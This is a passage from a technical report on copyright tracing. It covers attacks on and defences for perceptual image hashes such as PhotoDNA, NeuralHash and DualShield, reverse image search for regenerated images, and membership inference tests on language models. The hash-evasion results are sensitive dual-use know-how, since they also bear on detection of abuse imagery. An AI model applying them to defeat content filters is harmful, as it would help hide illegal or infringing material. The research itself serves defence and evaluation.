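The same methods can also force matches. Struppek and colleagues gave 91% of 10,000 unrelated pictures the exact hash of some picture in a database of about 20,000 dog photographs. In *Squint Hard Enough* (2023), Prokos, Fendley and colleagues mainly studied forced matches against PhotoDNA and PDQ, but they also produced pictures that evaded detection. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later found collisions in NeuralHash and PhotoDNA without using either system's internals, as they report in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. Forced matches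 could make a platform block harmless pictures or fill its review queue with false alarms.

### How much access evasion requires

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) later disputed these findings in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*. They tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash against black-box evasion attacks and found the algorithms fairly robust when changes to the image had to stay within realistic limits.

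Part of the disagreement probably comes from how much each study let the evader do. Jain and colleagues' method computed 800 hashes per step and needed a few hundred steps for most pictures, which is well over 100,000 hashes per picture. That is feasible when the hashing software is on the evader's own phone, the situation Jain and colleagues had in mind. On a video site, the evader would have to upload a file for each attempt and would usually learn only whether the site had flagged it. When a 2026 study limited a black-box evader to 1,500 queries, the evader defeated undefended NeuralHash only 35% of the time, even though every query returned a numerical score.

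Copyright enforcement mostly takes place on platforms' own servers, so the black-box results are more relevant to it as long as the hash stays secret. PDQ is public, and PhotoDNA was secret for 17 years until Deryck and colleagues reconstructed a function that behaves the same way. They found that anyone with the formula can calculate how a small change to a pixel affects the hash, and that the hash depends only on the sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the researchers' attacks work against the version now in use.

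A compromised hash is hard to replace if the original file is gone. Ofcom knows of no way to convert old hashes into new ones. Rights holders normally have the originals and can compute the new hashes, but organisations that keep lists of known abuse images often cannot.

### Atkscopes and CertPHash

Atkscopes, a 2025 attack by Zhang and colleagues, combines changes to an image at several levels of detail and transfers from one perceptual hash to another. An evader can therefore prepare a picture against one hash and use it against a second, with few or no queries to the second.

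Most defences are tested only against known attacks, and a new attack may defeat them. For their defence, CertPHash, Yang and colleagues trained new hash networks so that software could prove, for a given picture, that no change below a certain size would prevent a match. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that this requires training a special network, so it cannot protect hashes that platforms already use. They propose DualShield, a defence that can.

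### DualShield

DualShield leaves the hash unchanged and adds one step before a picture is public and another when somebody uploads a possible copy.

At upload, DualShield uses randomised smoothing. It adds random noise to both the reference and the query picture, compares them, repeats this many times with new noise, and takes the majority result, whereas an ordinary matcher compares them once. An evader usually pushes a picture just past the matching threshold, so with random noise many of the comparisons fall back on the matching side.

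Before publication, software hardens the picture by shifting each colour value slightly, by up to 16 of the 255 brightness levels, so that noisy near-duplicates match it more reliably and unrelated pictures still don't. The owner publishes the hardened version and registers it as the reference, so an evader has to start from it.

Sun and colleagues tested eight hashes: NeuralHash, DINOHash, the descriptor SSCD, three other learned hashes (HybridHash, SimDINO and ViT2Hash) and two CertPHash networks (C-PDNA and C-PDQ). They used 100 pictures from each of three datasets, two of photographs and one of Stable Diffusion images. For every hash, the threshold allowed up to 20% of the bits to differ. The white-box evader knew the hash, the threshold and the defence, but could not predict the noise. The researchers limited the size of the evader's changes to budgets of 40, 90 and 180.

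Averaged over hashes and budgets, white-box evasion fell from 98.6% to 11.8%, and black-box evasion from 20.6% to 1.3%. Smoothing alone reduced white-box evasion to 43.8% and black-box evasion only to 18.0%, so hardening accounted for much of the reduction. Within the 11.8% average, white-box evasion rose steeply with the size of the change, from 0.09% at the smallest budget to 4.6% at the middle one and 30.8% at the largest.

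| Hash | White-box evasion, before | After | After, largest budget | Ordinary edits missed, before | After | Unrelated pairs matched, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 100% | 20.6% | 60.0% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 0% |
| DINOHash | 100% | 14.0% | 39.3% | 0.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| HybridHash | 100% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| SSCD | 100% | 3.3% | 10.0% | 0.5% | 23.6% | 0% |
| SimDINO | 100% | 43.7% | 98.3% | 0.1% | 8.9% | 0% |
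| ViT2Hash | 100% | 12.0% | 35.7% | 0.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| C-PDNA | 94.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 5.7% |
| C-PDQ | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The largest budget allows a typical change of 52 brightness levels in every colour value, which does very visible damage. Pictures changed this much to evade the undefended hashes had a structural similarity of 0.17 to the originals. An evader who wants a presentable copy would have to stay closer to the smallest budget, about 12 levels, where the similarity was about 0.62 and DualShield stopped almost everything in the test.

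Singhi and colleagues wrote that adversarial training makes evasion extremely difficult even for someone with the network's full details, but they meant changes of less than about 8 levels per pixel. Even the smallest budget here exceeds that, so the 100% evasion rate against DINOHash before the defence does not contradict their claim. Black-box evaders succeeded 16% of the time against DINOHash and 35% of the time against NeuralHash.

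An evader who adapted better to DualShield's smoothing might do better than these figures suggest. Smoothing makes the result depend on many noisy comparisons, so an adaptive evader would normally look for a change that works on average over the noise. The description of the white-box attack doesn't mention this averaging.

### What a certified radius of 0.3 guarantees

DualShield also provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack. Suppose that two pictures match with probability p when the matcher adds noise of standard deviation σ. Changing the query by a distance d can reduce that probability to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result stays above one half, and the majority still says "match", as long as d is smaller than

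R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

R is the certified radius. Sun and colleagues used noise of 0.10 on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. They could not know p exactly, so they estimated it from 5,000 noisy comparisons and used a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence. The average radius was about 0.3 for every hash.

The radius is about 1/133 of the smallest attack budget, measured on the same scale. The distance combines the changes to all 786,432 colour values in a 512 by 512 pixel picture, so a distance of 0.3, spread evenly, changes each value by less than a tenth of one brightness level. The guarantee is mathematically sound, but it covers changes smaller than those from saving an ordinary image file, which requires rounding colour values to whole levels and typically moves a picture by about 1.0.

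The figure of 0.3 also provides little information about the hashes, because it is the highest score the test could give. The formula gives 0.2993 when all 5,000 comparisons agree, and seven of the eight hashes scored exactly that. Raising this maximum to 0.4 with the same noise would require about 218,000 comparisons per pair, all in agreement. Certifying the smallest attack budget with 5,000 comparisons would require noise with a standard deviation of more than 13, on a scale from 0 to 1, which would make any picture unrecognisable. The evidence that DualShield resists realistic evasion therefore comes from the attack tests, and its strength depends on how good those attacks were.

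### The costs of the defence

DualShield made SSCD harder to evade with white-box attacks but easier to evade with ordinary edits. After the defence was applied, SSCD missed 23.6% of copies with the mildest ordinary edits in the test, up from 0.5%. It missed 79% of pictures cropped to 90% of their width and height, and 69% of those rotated by two degrees. By comparison, a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the network, succeeded only 10% of the time with the largest budget. NeuralHash also missed 27% of copies with the same light crop after DualShield, having missed none before. The test did not include mirroring, which Struppek and colleagues had found to be one of NeuralHash's worst weaknesses.

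Hardening can also visibly alter the picture. Images hardened for C-PDQ had an average structural similarity of 0.99 to the originals, but those hardened for DINOHash averaged 0.70, and Sun and colleagues describe visible differences in texture. A photographer who sells prints may not accept such changes. The owner can choose weaker hardening, but it gives less protection.

C-PDQ's perfect scores against evasion are worthless in practice because it matched every unrelated pair in the test, with or without DualShield. A system that used it at the shared 20% threshold would flag every upload, though that threshold may not suit this hash. Leaving C-PDQ out raises the average white-box evasion rate after the defence from 11.8% to 13.5%, and at the largest budget from 30.8% to 35.2%. C-PDNA has a milder form of the same problem. It matched 5.7% of unrelated pairs, so an innocent upload would almost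 certainly match something in a catalogue of only a hundred works.

Even the zeros in the last column of the table are weak evidence, because Sun and colleagues checked only 2,000 unrelated pairs per hash. A hash that wrongly matched 0.05% of such pairs would have a better than one-in-three chance of producing no false matches in that test, but it would wrongly match each innocent upload to about 500 works in a catalogue of a million.

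Smoothing also takes a lot of computation at that scale, since the tested version made 100 noisy comparisons to reach a decision and 5,000 more to certify it. A platform could use ordinary hashes to draw up a shortlist and apply smoothing only to that, but a picture altered to evade the ordinary hash might never reach the shortlist. Hardening protects only pictures that their owners have not yet published. If a work is already in circulation, an evader can start from an unhardened copy, so smoothing is the only added protection the platform can use.

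## Reverse image search: finding the source of a regenerated image

Perceptual hashes can recognise a picture after somebody crops or compresses it. But someone can also regenerate the picture by giving it to an image generator and asking for the same scene again. This produces a new file that shows much the same thing as the original. To find the original, software has to search by content. Reverse image search takes a picture as its query and looks for related pictures in a large collection.

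### From query to match

A typical search has four steps.

1. A neural network turns the query into a descriptor, the list of numbers that places similar pictures close together. The copy-detection network SSCD, for example, shrinks the picture to 288 by 288 pixels and produces 512 numbers.
2. An index of the reference pictures' descriptors selects a small part of the collection to search.
3. The system estimates the distance between the query and each reference in that part, and lists the closest ones as candidates.
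4. A final check decides which candidates count as matches. It may be a distance threshold, a slower comparison of details or a decision by a person.

The search engine TinEye turns an uploaded picture into a fingerprint and, in about a second, compares it with the fingerprints of billions of pictures from the web. It doesn't use file names or metadata. It finds cropped, recoloured, resized or slightly rotated copies, but according to TinEye it cannot recognise what a picture shows, so it does not find different pictures of the same person or object. It may therefore treat a heavily regenerated picture as a different picture and miss its source.

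Google Lens matches images more loosely. According to Google, Lens compares the objects in a picture with other images and ranks the results by similarity and relevance, sometimes using words and metadata from the page where an image appears. After a recent update, it can search for several objects in a picture at once, according to Google's *Ask a Techspert*. This gives Lens a better chance of finding the source of a regenerated picture, but the source will appear among other pictures of the same subject, so a high rank is weak evidence of copying.

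### How an index can lose the source

Large collections need an index because comparing the query with every reference is slow. Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, measured how much accuracy is lost in exchange for the extra speed. Searching a million pictures exhaustively with SSCD took 252 milliseconds per query and 2,048 bytes of storage per picture. A common type of index reduced these to 0.38 milliseconds and 8 bytes.

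The index divides the space of possible descriptors into 4,096 cells, each with a central point, and files every reference under the nearest centre. It saves time by searching only the cell that the query falls into. It saves storage by cutting each descriptor into eight pieces and replacing each piece with the most similar of 256 standard ones, so the distances it calculates are estimates.

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, most descriptors lie close to a boundary between cells. A small edit can move a copy's descriptor across the boundary, and the search then never considers the original, however similar the two descriptors still are. If p is the probability that an edit moves a copy into another cell, then

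share of copies found ≤ 1 − p.

Loosening the match threshold does not help, because the threshold applies only to references that the search has reached. An evader who knew the index could alter a picture just enough to move it across a boundary, which may require a smaller change than making the two descriptors dissimilar.

### Active image indexing

Fernandez's remedy, active image indexing, slightly adjusts a picture's pixels before its owner publishes it. This moves the picture's descriptor away from the cell boundary and towards the simplified version stored in the index, so edited copies are more likely to stay in the right cell. The method puts most of the change in textured areas, where people are less likely to notice it, and takes about 40 milliseconds per picture on a graphics processor.

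Fernandez tested it on 10,000 pictures with 14 treatments, including no edit. On average, it raised the share of searches that returned the original first from 45% to 75%. The share rose from 72% to 99% for compressed copies, but only from 14% to 29% for crops and from 7% to 10% for one of the two rotations. Two watermarking methods that hid an identifying number in each picture averaged 42% and 48%, although one identified 92% of the cropped copies.

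Much of the improvement comes from the choice of index, because Fernandez deliberately used one that loses a lot of information to make the effect easier to see. The table shows results for copies with one to four random edits, with and without activation.

| Search method | Time per query | Bytes per picture | Original found first | With activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 252 ms | 2,048 | 90% | not reported |
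| 1 of 4,096 cells | 0.38 ms | 8 | 13% | 32% |
| 16 of 4,096 cells | 0.42 ms | 8 | 39% | 50% |
| 32 of 512 cells, less compression | 1.9 ms | 32 | 61% | 63% |

Searching 16 cells instead of one took only 0.04 milliseconds longer and helped more than activation did. With the most accurate index, activation added two percentage points. A platform that can run a more accurate index may therefore have little reason to alter its users' pictures. Activation, like the hardening step in DualShield, also cannot protect copies already in circulation.

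### Why regeneration is harder than editing

Cropping keeps some of the original pixels and recolouring changes them in a regular way, but a generator computes every pixel anew. In one common method, software adds noise to the original image and the model removes the noise while following a text prompt. The result usually has similar objects in similar places.

Copy detectors such as SSCD do poorly on regenerated images because they learned in training to ignore flips, rotations, crops and other artificial edits, but not the changes a generator makes. General-purpose descriptors match images by subject, so a regenerated photograph of a harbour may be no closer to its source than to thousands of photographs of other harbours.

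In *Origin Identification for Text-Guided Image-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) regenerated 5,000 pictures with each of seven generators, using prompts that asked for plausible changes, and searched for the originals among a million references. SSCD returned the original first in 12.5% of cases, the best existing copy detector in 25.7%, and CLIP, a general-purpose network that links pictures with text, in 1.8%. The references came from the same public collection that Fernandez used, where an exhaustive SSCD search found 90% of randomly edited copies.

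Training on regenerated pictures helps, but the improvement may not carry over to other generators. Wang and colleagues trained a descriptor on two million pictures from Stable Diffusion 2. It found 83.2% of originals for queries from that generator, but an average of 46.5% for queries from the other six. Each generator has its own look, and the descriptor had apparently learned to allow for only one. This matters because a rights holder seldom knows which generator somebody used.

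Their solution uses part of the generator itself. Many generators first compress a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and do their work there. The component that does this is the encoder. Suppose that E(o) is the latent of the original and E(g) that of the regenerated picture. Wang and colleagues derive

E(g) − E(o) = √((1 − a) / a) × (ε − ε′),

where ε is the noise added to the original, ε′ is the model's estimate of that noise, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the amount of noise rises. If the model estimates the noise well, the two latents stay close. The factor in front is 1/3 when a is 0.9 and 3 when a is 0.1, so the same estimation error moves the picture nine times as far under heavy regeneration as under light regeneration.

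Searching with the encoder's latents, without further training, found 47.0% of originals for Stable Diffusion 2 and 43.0% for the other generators. Wang and colleagues then multiplied the latents by a single matrix, trained to move each regenerated picture closer to its source and away from unrelated pictures. This raised the results to 86.6% and 84.5%, so the matrix worked almost as well on generators it had not been trained on.

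The paper also gives a proof that the matrix should work for other generators, but the experiment is better evidence. The proof relies on an observation that matrices learned for different generators stretch space by nearly proportional amounts, which they could do while stretching it in different directions.

Strong blurring and compression had little effect on the method, but these are generic edits rather than ones an evader designed to defeat it. The theory also doesn't cover some ways of generating one picture from another, such as InstructPix2Pix and IP-Adapter. Every query in the test had its original among the references, so the 84.5% figure doesn't measure how often the method would name the wrong picture when the true source was missing.

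### Searching without a known original

An image generated from a text prompt alone may have no source picture, but researchers have used descriptor search to find outputs that replicate training pictures. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) counted an output as a replication if it contained an object or background identical to one in a training picture, apart from minor variations. They compared ten descriptors on ten datasets, and SSCD did best on the five sets of artificially made copies.

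Such partial copies are a problem for any method that measures one distance between whole pictures. A generated picture that takes a car from one photograph and a tree from another can be very close to both only if the two photographs are close to each other, and they may not be. Somepalli and colleagues therefore also tried splitting descriptors into pieces, comparing the corresponding pieces and keeping the best score.

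"Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?" tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with captions from 9,000 training images, then searched for each output's closest match among 12 million training images that included those 9,000. About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, had a similarity above 0.5 to their closest match as measured by SSCD, a copy-detection model. Many of these contained clear copying, and some reused a particular sofa or background and changed the rest.

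Somepalli and colleagues considered 1.88% an underestimate because they had searched less than 0.6% of the training data. For example, the model could reproduce Munch's *The Scream*, but the search missed it because the painting was in the unsearched data. Two other problems could make the figure too high. Captions taken from the training data are more likely than ordinary prompts to trigger a memorised picture, and a high score doesn't always mean copying. The group's follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), used 100,000 prompts from real users and searched about 400 million pictures, and some of its highest scores came from outputs that merely had a simple texture.

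### Ratings by people

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Image Copy Detection for Diffusion Models*, tested whether descriptors match human judgments of replication. They built D-Rep, the dataset later used to test CopyJudge, by pairing 40,000 prompts with existing pictures whose titles had similar wording. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated a picture from each prompt, and ten trained raters scored from 0 to 5 how closely it replicated the existing picture.

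SSCD's scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with the ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's GPT-4V reached 0.47. PDF-Embedding (PDF-Emb in the CopyJudge comparison), which Wang and colleagues trained on most of D-Rep, reached 0.56 on the 4,000 pairs kept for testing. It gives each picture six descriptors, one for each possible rating, and predicts the rating for which the two pictures' descriptors match best. During training, a pair rated 3 also counts partly as a 2 or a 4, because neighbouring ratings describe similar degrees of copying.

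The researchers also collected, from each of seven generators, 100 pairs that people had given the highest rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, SSCD's average score for these pairs ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 across the generators, so the earlier threshold of 0.5 would probably have missed most of them. PDF-Embedding averaged about 0.8. But a high average proves little on its own, because one general-purpose network averaged about 0.65 on the same pairs even though its scores had almost no correlation with people's ratings on D-Rep.

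Wang and colleagues used PDF-Embedding to compare the outputs of six generators with 12 million existing pictures. The share of outputs it rated 4 or 5 ranged from 10.9% for SDXL to 20.2% for Midjourney. These percentages are based on the detector's ratings and may include many chance matches. With 12 million references, one false match per 100 million unrelated pairs would be enough to flag about 11% of outputs that copied nothing.

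Comparing each output with every reference took 84 milliseconds on one data-centre graphics processor. A photo agency with a few million pictures could therefore search all of them and avoid the misses that an index causes. At the same speed, searching a billion pictures would take about seven seconds per query, which is too slow for a public search engine.

SSCD is still used despite its low agreement with human judgments. *FPAN* (2025) proposes a way to reduce copying by generators. It measures success by the SSCD similarity between outputs and their nearest training images, and reports the 95th percentile. By that measure, a generator could appear to copy less when its copies have only become less exact.

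### Comparison with a retained original

A rights holder who suspects that a picture comes from a particular photograph can skip the search and compare the two directly. Hill (2026), in *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models*, tested whether this comparison can also identify the service that regenerated the photograph. Hill asked each of six commercial services to reproduce 200 pictures exactly, submitting each picture three times, and obtained 3,588 outputs.

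The method measures the average distance between descriptors of corresponding small patches in the output and the original, and the structural similarity of the two images. It then attributes the output to the service whose typical measurements are closest. It was right in 51.3% of cases, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

Hill also tried two methods that use only the output. One, based on the earlier system PRISM, compares a descriptor of the whole picture with the average for each service, and was right in 37.3% of cases. The other, AEROBLADE, passes the picture through several public encoders and checks which one reproduces it best. It was right in 22.2% of cases, but Hill's set of public encoders covered only one of the six services, SDXL.

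| Service | With the original | PRISM-style | AEROBLADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-image-1 | 69.4% | 52.4% | 71.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 68.8% | 48.0% | 31.7% |
| SDXL | 44.7% | 61.7% | 13.2% |
| Qwen Image Edit | 58.6% | 12.6% | 10.6% |
| Flux Kontext | 40.5% | 23.7% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 26.0% | 25.8% | 4.2% |

The last three services use models trained to edit pictures, and they usually returned images very close to the input. A descriptor of such an output mostly reflects what the photograph shows and carries little trace of the model. Comparing the output with the original removes the shared content and leaves the service's changes. This helped a great deal with Qwen and somewhat with Flux Kontext, but hardly at all with Gemini. The first three services redraw more of the picture and leave more traces, so the original is less necessary. For SDXL, the PRISM-style method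 did better without the original.

Hill concludes that having the original image matters more than the detector's design. The experiment supports this only for simple detectors, since Hill deliberately avoided training a classifier. Wang and colleagues trained one for origin identification, and it correctly identified which of seven generators had made a picture 95.9% of the time without using the original. The results are not directly comparable because the generators differed and Hill requested exact copies, which probably leave fewer traces. But they suggest that a trained detector could close some of the gap.

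An accuracy of 51.3% is too low to justify accusing a particular company, especially as the test assumed that one of six known services had made the picture. Keeping the original is more useful in practice. The owner doesn't depend on a search engine having indexed the work, and comparing two pictures is far less likely to produce a chance match than searching millions. A file with a reliable date can also help show which picture came first.

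Hill's experiments also suggest that active indexing may not survive regeneration. In a separate test, Hill sent 25 pictures to gpt-image-1 with and without nearly invisible changes. On average, the outputs from the changed pictures were no further from the originals than the outputs from the unchanged ones. The changes had a different purpose from activation, but a service that redraws the whole picture would probably erase both.

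### Missing sources and shared sources

Even a perfect descriptor can find only works that are in the index. TinEye warns that a search with no results means only that the picture is not in its index, and that the picture may still be on social media or on pages TinEye has not yet reached. If an illustrator shares work only in a private group or sells only prints, the work may never be indexed, but someone who has seen it can still photograph and regenerate it. A search may then return the closest picture in the index, which could belong to someone else.

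A close match also doesn't show who copied whom. If a search engine indexes a regenerated picture before the original, the copy will appear older. Two similar pictures may both come from a third, such as Hokusai's *Great Wave*, which anyone may copy. Popular pictures also appear in many places. In Somepalli and colleagues' study, the training pictures that Stable Diffusion replicated most closely appeared in the dataset 34 times on average, so a search could return dozens of identical files without showing which one the owner posted.

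A middling score could belong to a close imitation or to a new picture that alludes to a well-known one. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) examined generated pictures that refer to famous images and compared their PDF-Embedding ratings with separate measures of how recognisable the reference was and how much the picture transformed it. Among pictures rated from 2 to 4, both measures covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. Telling the two cases apart, and establishing which picture came first, requires evidence from outside the two files, such as a dated original or the generator's record of what its user uploaded.

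## Membership inference: can a model's behaviour show what it was trained on?

Membership inference tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a particular work was in its training data. A rights holder who objects to the training itself needs evidence about the model, because comparing an output with a protected work cannot settle whether the model trained on that work. Training adjusts a model to predict its training data better, so an item from that data (a member) should be slightly easier for the model to predict than a similar item from outside it (a non-member).

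### Three tests

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Let ℓₜ be the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually appeared at position t. For a text of T tokens,

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ℓₜ.

A low loss means that the model predicted the text well. The loss test classifies a text as a member of the training set if its loss is below a threshold. But some texts are easy for any model to predict. A recipe written yesterday in stock phrases may have a lower loss than a difficult poem that the model trained on.

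Min-K% tries to reduce this problem by ignoring the easy tokens. It averages the log-probabilities of the K% of tokens that the model found least likely, often 20%:

Min-K% = (1/|H|) × Σ ℓₜ, for t in H,

where H is the set of those tokens and |H| is how many there are. An unseen text usually contains a few words that the model did not predict, such as an odd name, and training on the text should have made those words more predictable. A higher score therefore suggests membership.

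A likelihood-ratio test corrects for difficulty by using a reference model that did not train on the text. If ℓₜ′ is the reference model's log-probability for the same token,

reference ratio = (1/T) × Σ (ℓₜ − ℓₜ′).

Suppose a model gives the five tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The loss is 0.97, and the Min-20% score, which uses only the third token, is −2.30. If the reference model gives the third token a probability of 0.05 and has the same probabilities for the others, the reference ratio is ln(2)/5, or about 0.14. The other four tokens cancel out, however easy or hard they are to predict.

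With small models, researchers can go further and train many copies, some with the item and some without. They then calculate

Λ = P(observed loss | trained with the item) / P(observed loss | trained without it),

and treat a large Λ as evidence of membership.

All of these tests need the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not reveal. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only the model's text output. It gives the model the opening of a document, asks for several continuations and measures how much of the real continuation they reproduce. On passages from Wikipedia, it had an AUC of 0.62 to 0.64 for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Newer models such as GPT-4o were harder to test.

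### Differences in date and topic

The Wikipedia figures have a serious weakness, which Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge. The members were articles written before 2017, and the non-members were written after 2023. A model that finished training in 2021 will predict the text of an article about a 2023 election poorly because of its subject, so a test can separate old articles from new ones without detecting membership. Debeshee Das and colleagues demonstrated the problem on several published benchmarks, where simple classifiers that never used the model beat the best reported membership tests.

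Topic can mislead a test in the same way. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) compared sets of 13 scientific papers with posts from the question site StackExchange. The model had trained on none of these papers or posts, but the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. The model had trained on other papers from the same preprint server, arXiv, which made all such papers easier to predict.

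When Banaei and colleagues compared members with non-members of the same source, length and difficulty, the simple tests lost nearly all their power to tell them apart. The loss test and Min-K%, which both mainly measure how hard a text is to predict, had AUCs of 0.519 and 0.527.

### Why Zhang and colleagues reject these tests as proof

A careful researcher can match dates and topics in an experiment. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that this would still not let a rights holder prove that a commercial model was trained on their work, even with better tests than today's.

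1. To convince a judge, the rights holder must show that the test would rarely accuse a developer who had not used the work. The test needs a known, low false-positive rate.
2. That rate depends on how models trained without the work behave. It is the chance that such a model would still give the work a score past the threshold.
3. Measuring that chance requires training the same model again without the work. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and could not afford to repeat it.
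4. The available substitutes for retraining measure something else.
5. The rights holder therefore cannot state the false-positive rate, and the developer can plausibly call the score a coincidence.

One substitute is to run the test on works too new to be in the training data and count how many it flags. Differences in date distort the result, but Zhang and colleagues also find a deeper problem. The procedure averages over works when it should average over models. Suppose that, by chance, half of the models trained without a certain essay give it a loss of 0 and the other half give it a loss of 1, while all of them give every other unseen text a loss of 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 has a false-positive rate of 50% for the essay, but the rate would appear to be zero if measured on the other texts.

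A rights holder could instead compare works published just before the training data ends with works published just after. The two groups are more alike, but the comparison doesn't measure the error rate for older works. It can also fail because developers' stated cut-off dates are unreliable. If a developer copied a newspaper's website a year before the official cut-off, none of the articles in the comparison would be in the training data.

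Comparing a published work with its unpublished drafts avoids the problem of dates, but once a work is published, other web pages repeat its details. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and might equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on none of the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because it would have trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages. For the same reason, ChatGPT's ability to summarise a book, which some authors cited when they sued OpenAI, does not show that it trained on the book's text.

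The argument is convincing about proof in the strict sense of a result with a known error rate. It doesn't show that a membership score carries no information, only that a rights holder usually can't say how much. The third premise is also about present access and cost. Some developers publish their data and code, and a court can order others to disclose theirs. (Zhang and colleagues also accept three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem: random strings planted before publication, watermarked data, and long passages extracted from the model.)

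### The OLMo 2 experiment

Banaei and colleagues carried out a version of the missing comparison using OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter language model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). AI2 published the model's training data, its code and the random seed that fixes the order of the data, so the researchers could repeat a stage of training with chosen documents inserted and use AI2's own run as the model trained without them. The stage covers 50 billion tokens and follows training on 4 trillion.

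They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. The documents in each pair had similar sources and lengths, and the model predicted them about equally well before the stage began. They chose one document from each pair for training by coin flip. The inserted documents replaced 0.135% of the tokens, and the rest of the data and its order stayed the same. The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the document was inserted once and a search of the earlier training data had found no overlap of 40 words or more.

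On average, training had a clear effect. An inserted document gained 0.0221 more log-probability per token than its partner, equivalent to about 2% more probability for each token, and it gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. But the differences had a standard deviation of 0.0309, larger than the average gain, so a single threshold separated members from non-members poorly.

| Reference model | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | Pairs needed to test a collection |
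|---|---|---|---|
| None (loss test) | 0.519 | 1.4% | not reported |
| Published model from before this stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| AI2's run with the data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| AI2's run with the data in the same order | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

The last row uses the exact counterfactual, a model that differs only in the inserted documents. Even then, the test missed more than 96% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Having this model, which Zhang and colleagues say nobody has, would therefore not be enough to identify most single documents. A reference model retrained with the data in another order worked almost as well, so small imperfections in the reference model are not the main obstacle.

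The 3.8% may be somewhat too low for a dispute about one work. AI2's run lacked all the inserted documents, so the comparison also included their effects on each other. Papers held out of training gained 0.0421 per token just because the model had trained on similar papers, while insertion itself added only 0.0232. The indirect gain varied between documents, which added noise that a comparison with a model missing a single work would not have. But each inserted document began exactly where one of the model's training windows began, which made detection easier.

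Adjusting each score for the document's own variability raised the share caught to 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of document instead raised it to 16.5%, and doing both raised it to 31.4%. The 16.5% figure is an average of very different results. The test caught 52.0% of StackExchange posts, which are short and formulaic, but only 5.5% of full scientific papers, which are much longer. To use this method, a rights holder would need documents of the same kind as the disputed work that were not in the training data.

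Repetition helped much more. For scientific papers, the share detected at a 1% false positive rate rose from 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level, so one or two held-out papers determined the threshold. Still, they suggest that a test is much more likely to detect training on a song lyric that appears on dozens of websites than on an obscure report.

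Later training weakened the trace but did not remove it. Documents inserted early in the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by its end. They were still about as detectable as documents inserted late, because the early training steps were larger and left a stronger initial trace. The further training that turns the model into an assistant preserved 89% of the average effect.

### What a positive result is worth to a judge

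A test that flags 3.8% of members and 1% of non-members produces a flag 3.8 times as often when the model trained on the work as when it did not. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the flag = odds before × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate).

A judge who thought the two possibilities equally likely would start with odds of 1 to 1, and a flag would raise them to 3.8 to 1, or 79%. A judge who started at 10% (1 to 9) would reach 30% (3.8 to 9), a substantial increase that still leaves innocence more likely than not. With the adjusted score that caught 8.8% of members, the two judges would reach 90% and 49%.

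If the test does not flag the work, the judge learns almost nothing. The test does not flag 96.2% of works that were in the training data and 99% of works that were not, so a judge who initially put the chance that the model was trained on the work at 50% would lower it only to 49.3%. The developer could not use this result as a defence.

If a rights holder searched a large archive for works to sue over, and the model had been trained on only 0.2% of the candidates, more than 99 in 100 of the works flagged as training data would be flagged wrongly.

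These calculations are possible because Banaei and colleagues knew the false-positive rate. If the true rate for a disputed work were 3.8% instead of 1%, a flag would not be evidence that the model was trained on it. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, give a reason to expect such errors. They found that tests with a low overall false-positive rate often flagged non-members that closely resembled a member, at up to several thousand times the overall rate. An accused developer could show a judge these false alarms and ask for dismissal. Rezaei and Liu compare the problem to DNA evidence, where experts calculate the chance of a coincidental match for the relevant population because genetic variants are more common in some groups.

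### Testing a whole collection

Many rights holders own more than one work, and weak evidence from each can add up. A collection-level test, also called dataset inference, compares the scores of the suspected works with those of comparable non-members. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the number of matched pairs needed is roughly

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 0.0309 / 0.0221)² ≈ 12.1,

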